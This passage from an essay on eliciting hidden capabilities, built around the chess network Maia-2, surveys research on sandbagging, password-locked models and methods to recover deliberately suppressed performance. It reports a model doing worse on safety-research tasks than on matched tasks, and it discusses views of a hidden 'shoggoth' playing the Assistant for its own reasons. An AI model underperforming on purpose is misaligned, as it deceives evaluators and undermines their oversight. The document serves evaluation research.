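where v is the behaviour of interest, π the conditions and θ the properties of the system, which stay fixed. A researcher has to propose which conditions matter, measure them independently of the results, and then vary them. Voudouris and colleagues criticise evaluations that report only an average or a worst case, because neither shows how performance depends on the conditions.

### Applying the answers to Maia-2

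Suppose a website offers Maia-2 only at ratings below 1200. In the positions from the study by Jiao and colleagues, the network blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at its highest. The table shows what each answer implies in this case.

| What counts as the network's skill | Result for Maia-2 |
|---|---|
| Default behaviour on the website | Finds the best move 14.4 per cent of the time |
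| Best performance at any rating | Finds the best move every time at the top setting |
| Best performance after a small intervention, at ratings below 1200 | Finds the best move 42.7 per cent of the time with steering and 82.8 per cent with retrained output layers |
| Prediction | Matches about 53 per cent of human moves in ordinary games and has no playing strength of its own |
| Function from conditions to performance | Finds the best move 14.4, 44.3, 62.1, 77.9 and 89.4 per cent of the time in five rating bands, from below 1200 to 1800–1999 |

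The perfect score at the top setting follows from that choice of positions. The 82.8 per cent is an average over 71 specialised networks, none of which has been shown to play that well in general. Changing the rating is also a much smaller intervention than retraining almost two million weights. Anyone who accepts results from small interventions should therefore accept the result at the top setting too, unless the question is specifically what the network could do with its activations at low ratings.

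The website could raise the result for default behaviour from 14.4 to 89.4 per cent by offering higher ratings, without changing the network. Default behaviour is therefore a poor description of the network, though it describes the website's product well.

The function contains the most information and allows more precise comparisons. Voudouris and colleagues suggest comparing systems by the conditions under which their success rate crosses some threshold. The lowest rating band in which the original Maia-2 finds the best move more than half the time is 1400 to 1599. With steering, it is 1200 to 1399. But their framework treats the system as fixed, so a steered or retrained network is a different system with its own function. The framework doesn't determine how much of the improvement to credit to the original.

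### Playing well without trying to

Harding and Sharadin argue that even reliable success isn't enough for an ability. Someone might correctly separate forged vases from genuine ones because all the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. That person would be sorting by condition, and their success at spotting forgeries would be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying here means only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output.

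One suggested way to test this is to change the input. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

A similar test on Maia-2 might show that it never tries to find the best move at any setting, in which case the definition would have no attempts to judge it by. The tester would alter a position so that a different move becomes best but novices would still play the same one. If Maia-2 keeps its choice at a low setting, it is trying to predict novices, and its blunders don't show that it is unable to play well. At the highest setting, predicting strong players and finding the best move usually lead to the same choice, so the tester would need positions in which strong players reliably go wrong. A good predictor should make the same mistakes in those positions.

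Harding and Sharadin mention a revised definition of ability that addresses a related problem. Someone may be able to dance but become so nervous when trying to that they only flail about. The revised definition asks whether the person could try something else that would typically lead to dancing. Maia-2 can predict the moves of players rated 2000 or more, and doing so typically produces good chess, so by this definition it can play good chess even if it only ever tries to predict. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that all the playing strength belongs to the people Maia-2 imitates. Those people explain why it plays the way it does, but the network still has to find the moves in positions that none of them has seen.

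### One strong reasoner with learned limits

Two networks could perform identically under every condition and still work differently inside. *What Kinds of Algorithms Do Multi-Human Imitators Learn?*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by Joar Skalse, lists several ways a network might imitate many people. Skalse and the post's other author describe the list as speculation from less than an hour's thought and expect each item to be wrong as stated, but the list is useful because its items lead to different predictions.

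One hypothesis is that the network contains a single reasoner, better than any of the people it learned from, and a set of limits for each kind of person. The limits cover that kind of person's gaps in knowledge, biases and reasoning ability. A chess network of this sort would contain one strong player and instructions for weakening it to 1100, 1500 or any other rating.

The main argument for this is that storing one reasoner and a list of limits could take far less space than storing every person separately, because people have so much in common. In chess, for example, players of different strengths often choose the same move. For factual knowledge, a weak version of the hypothesis is almost certainly true. A large language model has learned from text on more subjects and in more programming languages than any one person could master, so it stores more knowledge than it uses when it imitates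 any single author.

The other hypotheses on the list differ in how much the imitated people share:

- The network has a separate routine for each person or group and picks the one that fits the prompt. Fine-tuning could then produce a slightly different person but not a much more capable one.
- The network places the author on a map of possible people, and each point on the map switches some knowledge and abilities on and others off. Fine-tuning would again struggle to produce superhuman performance, because no point on the map switches everything on.
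- The network reasons about the author from a general model of the world, working out what someone who knows one thing but not another would write. Fine-tuning could in effect tell it that the author knows everything and reasons perfectly.
- The network reasons in much the same way as people do, but far better, and is also an excellent psychologist. It works out the answer for itself and separately works out what the author would say.

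The most serious alternative to treating the model as a single reasoner is treating it as a map of possible people. Knowledge may be scattered through a network so that each piece is available only in contexts like those it came from. A model might use a fact about heat correctly in text that reads like a physicist's but fail to use it in a cookery column. Plausibly, no single prompt can bring all of a model's knowledge together, but it is much less plausible that no method could, including retraining, because the knowledge would have to be permanently divided into pieces that happen to match what individual people know.

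The experiments by Abreu and colleagues support a position in between. Their model had trouble linking facts from different simulated experts, but it did much better when it wrote out the intermediate step, and could then combine many of them.

The best evidence that chess models share computation across skill levels is that output layers trained only on Maia-2's activations at its highest skill setting also worked well at its lowest. But the shared computation could be that of a basic player, with the network adding more calculation when it imitates better ones. Litman found that deeper attention heads gain influence in Maia-3 as the rating rises, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the network weakens a strong player. However, Litman did not test the feed-forward steps, which could still be doing that.

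Chess-GPT also shows little sign of hidden ability. Adding the skill vector barely improved its play in normal games. A better vector might help more, but a network that could play much better should have improved more than this. Chess networks of this size are probably no stronger than the best players they can predict, apart from gains from a low temperature.

### Simulators and the characters they produce

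The pseudonymous writer janus proposed a different view in September 2022. According to a summary by the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, rather than an agent with a goal, a servant that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. A simulator continues a text much as the laws of physics continue the motion of objects. Those laws govern both beginners and grandmasters but have no chess skill of their own.

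In one of janus's examples, a user got a stupid answer from the model, then got a much better one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. In the simulator view, the model was only continuing a text that contained a question, so the first reply was not a failure to answer. The second prompt made a good answer a more likely continuation.

On the simulator view, the skill belongs to the simulated character, which doesn't exist until the input specifies it. A low rating in the input therefore isn't holding back a stronger player. The network still limits how skilled the character can be, since it can't produce moves its weights can't compute. So the view holds both that a predictor's own skill is prediction and that the best performance any prompt can elicit is a fact about the network.

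Maia-2 and Chess-GPT fit this view fairly well. Changing the rating or adding a vector makes their play better or worse, and the experiments gave no evidence that it returns to a particular level. Post-trained assistants fit less well, because they tend to keep answering correctly when a user asks them to act as a struggling pupil.

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator". He argues that a person who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly a flint-like process with a small extra part that decides which flint to be. Likewise, we shouldn't expect a good predictor of people to be mostly a human-like process with a small part that decides which human to be. This argument counts against a network with a separate routine for each person, but it is compatible with a single strong reasoner. A reviewer of the essay objects that it establishes only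 that the training task is prediction. The essay's title is about what the trained networks are, which is a separate question. Chess illustrates the reviewer's point, since very different internal mechanisms could give Maia-2 the same loss.

### What might stand behind the character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend the simulator view to assistants. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The character's errors and the network's errors can then have different causes. They give the example of a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe it too, or may be using the number for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

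Chess blunders divide in a similar way. If Maia-2 misses a checkmate at a rating of 1100 but finds it at 1500, the mistake belongs to the character it is imitating, because the same weights can produce the right move. If it misses a move at every rating, the network may be unable to find it, or it may be predicting that even strong players would miss it. A blunder that served some aim of the network's own would be the equivalent of a coded message, but no experiment has found one.

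Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything behind the Assistant has aims of its own, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. At the other, it is like an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple "router" that switches between characters to achieve something none of them wants, such as keeping users engaged. There could also be another human-like character behind the Assistant, like an actor playing a role, or an implied author whose story has the Assistant turn bad later.

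In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to announce the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the model would get a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. A neutral simulation of the user shouldn't favour the task that the Assistant prefers, so Claude's result is some evidence against the strictest operating-system view. The researchers don't think their observations do much to decide between the views overall. But the base model's result is the relevant one for pure predictors like Maia-2, and it shows no such preference.

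Networks can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement learning from random initial weights, without any human games. Such a network has nobody to imitate, so its playing strength couldn't be anyone else's. Doubts about whether a network has a skill level of its own come from how it learned, and they may fade as reinforcement learning makes up more of a language model's training.

### Three claims about hidden skill

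Discussions of weak play often treat three claims as one: that the network retains knowledge it doesn't use, that it contains a strong all-round player, and that this player chooses to hold back. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

There is good evidence that Maia-2 retains simple facts about the board at every rating. But a player also has to judge which of those facts matter in a given position.

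Maia-2's weights support a better player than the novice, since raising the rating produces one. It is disputed whether this better player is already active while the network imitates the novice. The retrained output layers don't establish that it is, because each one helped only with its own concept. But each was also trained on only one concept, so it had little chance to improve play in general. A fairer test would train one output layer on the novice's activations for half of the concepts and try it on ordinary positions that involve the other half. If the network played much better there, the novice's activations would have to contain something like a general judgement of which moves are good.

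The claim that a player chooses to hold back needs different evidence. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which vary with the difficulty of a task, from propensities, which vary with incentives. A system that holds back on purpose should perform differently when the incentives change but the difficulty doesn't. This test can't be applied to Maia-2, because its only inputs are a position and two ratings. Lowering a rating doesn't make the position harder or create an incentive to lose, and winning a game never reduced the network's loss in training.

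Everyday language can easily imply that a model is holding back. Marks and colleagues write that base models can produce high-quality code but "often choose not to", because such code isn't always the most probable continuation. The probability alone explains the behaviour, so there is no need to assume a choice. Even a network that works out a strong move and then plays a weaker one need not be holding back. Leela's network did this in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, although it was trained to win.

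Jiao and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that language models conceal their abilities. With an assistant, though, researchers can test for concealment directly by changing the prompt's description of what will happen if the model does well, while keeping the task the same.

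## What default outputs reveal about capability

If a network plays strong chess under some reasonable prompt, it is able to play strong chess. If it plays weak chess, it may be unable to do better, or it may be predicting the moves of a weak player. Success is therefore much better evidence of a capability than failure is of its absence.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses it if it does so under some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the ability. An evaluator can therefore show that a model possesses a capability by finding one such prompt, but would have to rule out all the prompts nobody has tried to show that it doesn't.

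The blog post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes an early example. In ordinary conversation, ChatGPT-3.5 could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. When it was told that it was a grandmaster and given the full record of the game before every move, it played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at an estimated rating of about 1000, and checkmated the weakest version of Stockfish on Lichess in 22 moves. The post suggests, as a guess, that the full record made the difference because it looked like the game records the model had learned from. GPT-4 played long legal games even in ordinary conversation.

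The author later noted that the post understated ChatGPT's chess ability, citing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is a different model. The post also covers only a handful of games. Still, anyone who judged ChatGPT-3.5 by ordinary conversation would have concluded that it didn't know the rules.

### When the default understates ability

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would usually pass. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability that a model has some ability at 50 per cent. A model with the ability passes the test 30 per cent of the time, and a model without it 1 per cent. A pass then raises the probability to 97 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 41 per cent. If a model with the ability would pass 95 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 5 per cent. Repeating the test with the same prompt adds less evidence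 than it seems to, because a prompt that leads the model to imitate a weak author will usually do so every time.

A capable predictive model is likely to fail when the context suggests a weak author, such as a player with a low rating or a history of blunders. When the context suggests a strong author, its default output should be much closer to its best. Chess-GPT fits this pattern, since adding the skill vector recovered about half of the performance the model lost after random openings but helped little in normal games.

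The clues that lead a model to give weaker output can be easy to overlook. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Weak output can also have causes other than imitation. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16 per cent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

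Jiao and colleagues recommend that evaluators vary the context and test whether limited interventions reveal stronger performance. For a language model, the context includes the system instructions and any description of a role. If performance differs greatly between contexts, the default may be far below the model's best. Small differences are less informative, because all the contexts might suggest the same kind of author.

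### Password-locked models

An elicitation method is hard to judge without knowing what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by creating the hidden ability themselves. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A password-locked model is rather like a Maia-2 with only two rating settings, where the evaluator knows only the lower one. The locked model's performance with the password shows how much a perfect elicitation method would recover.

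The study covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the stronger performance without using the password.

In the three tasks that required a written answer, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. In the code-explanation task, the models improved quickly but never reached their level with the password. The researchers say this is because the password-protected skill came from reinforcement learning, which had produced better results than imitating the reference answers.

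The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often did much worse than with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Without good demonstrations, an evaluator can still use reinforcement learning if there is a way to check answers. In one version, researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It worked less well in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produces a correct solution for training to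 reward. It failed completely when the locked model imitated random text.

These locks may be easier to undo than a natural gap between displayed and latent skill. The researchers had deliberately trained the strong behaviour, which could make it unusually easy to restore. Most of the models had also learned the weak behaviour late, through fine-tuning, whereas Maia-2 learned weak and strong play together. A smaller experiment came closer to Maia-2's case. Networks with 18 million parameters learned to apply sequences of simple functions, and some had the lock from the start of training. Those networks took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that acquired the lock later, but still few.

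### Comparing the procedures

According to Redwood Research, the two common ways to elicit a capability are prompting and fine-tuning for that capability. Lowering the temperature, steering, and retraining the output layer change more than prompting does but less than fine-tuning does.

Changing the prompt or the stated skill doesn't change the model's weights, so if performance improves, the model already had the ability. A lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the ability is missing. Examples of correct answers in the prompt did not help Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, and the only prompts that did help contained something very close to the password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also found prompting unreliable on locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

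Sampling at a low temperature shows whether a good answer is already the model's most likely one. It removes scattered mistakes but not the ones that the imitated people share, and it doesn't change whom the model imitates. The locked models were still weak at a temperature of 0. So was Maia-2 at low ratings, where its 14.4 per cent counts only its top-ranked moves, the ones it would play at that temperature.

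Steering can do much better if the weak and strong conditions differ along a single direction in the activations. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared a model's average activations on 40 questions when it answered well and when it answered badly. At one layer, they then set the activations' position along the line between the two averages to its value for good answers. They measured the result as

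R = (accuracy after the edit − weak accuracy) / (strong accuracy − weak accuracy),

so R = 1 means that the edit closed the whole gap. It restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 0.96. By their account, the edit has to come after the last layer that adds the signal to answer badly and before the layer where that signal affects the answer. It failed at every layer in models whose training had spread the weak behaviour across many layers, so a failed attempt at steering doesn't show that the ability is missing.

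Steering also needs examples of the strong condition, and an evaluator who has those already knows that the model can do the task. Steering is more useful when the direction comes from one situation and is tested in another. In Chess-GPT, for example, a vector from normal games improved play after random openings.

Retraining the output layer tests whether the final activations contain enough information for a better answer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so retraining can't add a calculation they never made. But the new layer can learn shortcuts, which is one reason to interpret the rise from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent in Maia-2 cautiously.

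Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so it can reach abilities that the other procedures miss, but it can also teach new ones, and it isn't always the most effective method. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several procedures on models instructed to answer badly and on password-locked models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two columns for instructed models show MMLU results, where the unaltered models scored 24.3 (Mistral) and 27.3 (Qwen).

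| Procedure | Mistral-24B, instructed | Qwen3-32B, instructed | Base Mistral, password-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 57.8 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 30.8 | 67.8 | 57.0 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 64.9 | 57.1 | 39.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1 | 63.6 | 28.2 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 71.4 | 70.3 | 52.3 |

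The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which compares the weak and strong conditions and adjusts only the heads whose links to related heads weaken most. No procedure was best for all three models. Putting five examples in the prompt made Mistral-24B worse, but it worked better than anything else on Qwen and recovered twice as much as full fine-tuning on the locked model. Fine-tuning results also varied between runs, by about ±19 points on Qwen and ±17 on the locked model. An evaluator who tried one procedure once could easily have underestimated any of these models.

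The locked model's poor result after fine-tuning seems to conflict with the finding by Taylor and colleagues that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model they worked with. The test format may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, and Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples in that format. Taylor and colleagues worked with only a few locked models, so their result doesn't establish that one demonstration is generally enough.

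When good demonstrations aren't available, fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers and then applying reinforcement learning seems to work best. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that this combination reliably restored performance, while neither step was reliable alone. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that it recovered 88 to 99 per cent of full performance. The fine-tuning makes the model attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

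### Telling elicitation from teaching

When a model improves after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an existing ability or created a new one. The final score doesn't show which happened, and neither does the initial score, because a hidden ability and a missing one look the same before training. The amount of training needed is better evidence.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure it. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

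EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L),

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. It estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model has absorbed from the data.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.2 after 100 examples. The first model's loss falls to 0.2 after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits. The second's falls steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 100 × 0.9, or 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks like a case of elicitation and the second like teaching.

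A single example can be enough for elicitation because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be answered correctly with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One demonstration shows the model which kind of answer the user wants, but it couldn't teach arithmetic to a model that didn't already know any.

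EDL can mislead when a model quickly learns the required answer format, because this lowers the loss without revealing any hidden skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons should use the same one. A simple way to check the measurement is to train a model on random labels. EDL should then be near zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new examples.

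*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to language models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to a comparable level, and controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained parameters instead, and found that training between a few thousand and tens of thousands of them closed 95 per cent of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Each output layer that Jiao and colleagues retrained has about 1.9 million parameters, so the size of their intervention does little to rule out teaching.

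Testing a model on tasks that its fine-tuning didn't cover is another way to tell whether the training taught it a skill or uncovered one it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model solved about 3 per cent of mathematics problems without the password. After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as geometry, it solved roughly 45 per cent across all areas. It could hardly have learned algebra and number theory from geometry solutions. When a model was locked on both mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on demonstrations from one also improved its performance on the other.

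A lack of transfer is weaker evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a subject outside the lock did little to undo it, and Taylor and colleagues got the same result when they trained on tasks their models already performed normally. In both cases the models had the ability, but the training didn't involve the behaviour that hid it. Demonstrations apparently need to come from a task on which the model is underperforming.

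Evaluators can also give the same training to a control network with random initial weights. If the control improves as much as the original, the training must have supplied the skill. A chess model can easily improve more than this control, because a random network hasn't even learned to recognize where the pieces are. The original Maia network for 1100-rated players would be a more demanding control for Maia-2, since it has learned to play chess, but only from weak players. If a few hundred expert positions improved Maia-2 much more than the older network, that would be good evidence that Maia-2 already had most of the skill, although the two networks also differ in design.

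### Telling a model that it is an expert

If an assistant's default answers imitated an average person, telling it that it is an expert should make them more accurate. Recent tests have found no consistent improvement. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert descriptions usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the description lowered performance, in the worst case by almost 30 percentage points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that such prompts don't improve performance uniformly.

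Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made models less accurate on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 per cent to 68.0 with a short persona and to 66.3 with a long one. In a separate test, where a language model graded written answers out of 10, expert personas lowered the average coding score by 0.65 points but raised the score for extracting information from text by the same amount. The gains came mostly in tasks that reward structure, tone and format.

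In one example, a Mistral model given no description of its role correctly answered that the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. When described as a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 and concluded that nine outcomes give a total below 3. The researchers suggest that the description pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

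The study also included models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. These improved at reasoning, coding and science whichever expert they were told to be, and a matching expert did no better than a randomly chosen one. The gain therefore seems to come from the longer prompt, though without the random descriptions for comparison it would have looked like hidden expertise. The study included small models such as Qwen2.5-7B, so larger and newer models may respond differently.

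There are two main explanations for why an expert label adds so little. Post-training rewards good answers, so an assistant may already answer like the most capable author it can imitate. In that case, its default answers hardly understate its ability, at least in this respect. Alternatively, the model may largely ignore a stated skill level, as seems true of the assistants that kept answering correctly when told to act as fifth-graders. The lack of improvement would then be no evidence of how close the default is to the model's best.

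Evaluators could separate these explanations by asking the model the same questions with a novice label, an expert label and no label. If the novice label lowers accuracy and the expert label doesn't raise it, the model responds to stated skill, and its default accuracy is probably near the highest that such labels can produce. Chess-GPT showed this pattern in normal games, where only subtracting the skill vector made much difference. If neither label changes accuracy, the test is uninformative.

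Taylor and colleagues found that one correct demonstration sometimes raised the scores of models that had no lock. This made the locked models harder to identify, but it also suggests that ordinary models can perform below their ability by default. Some of these models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the demonstration may have helped partly by suppressing those habits or showing the expected format.
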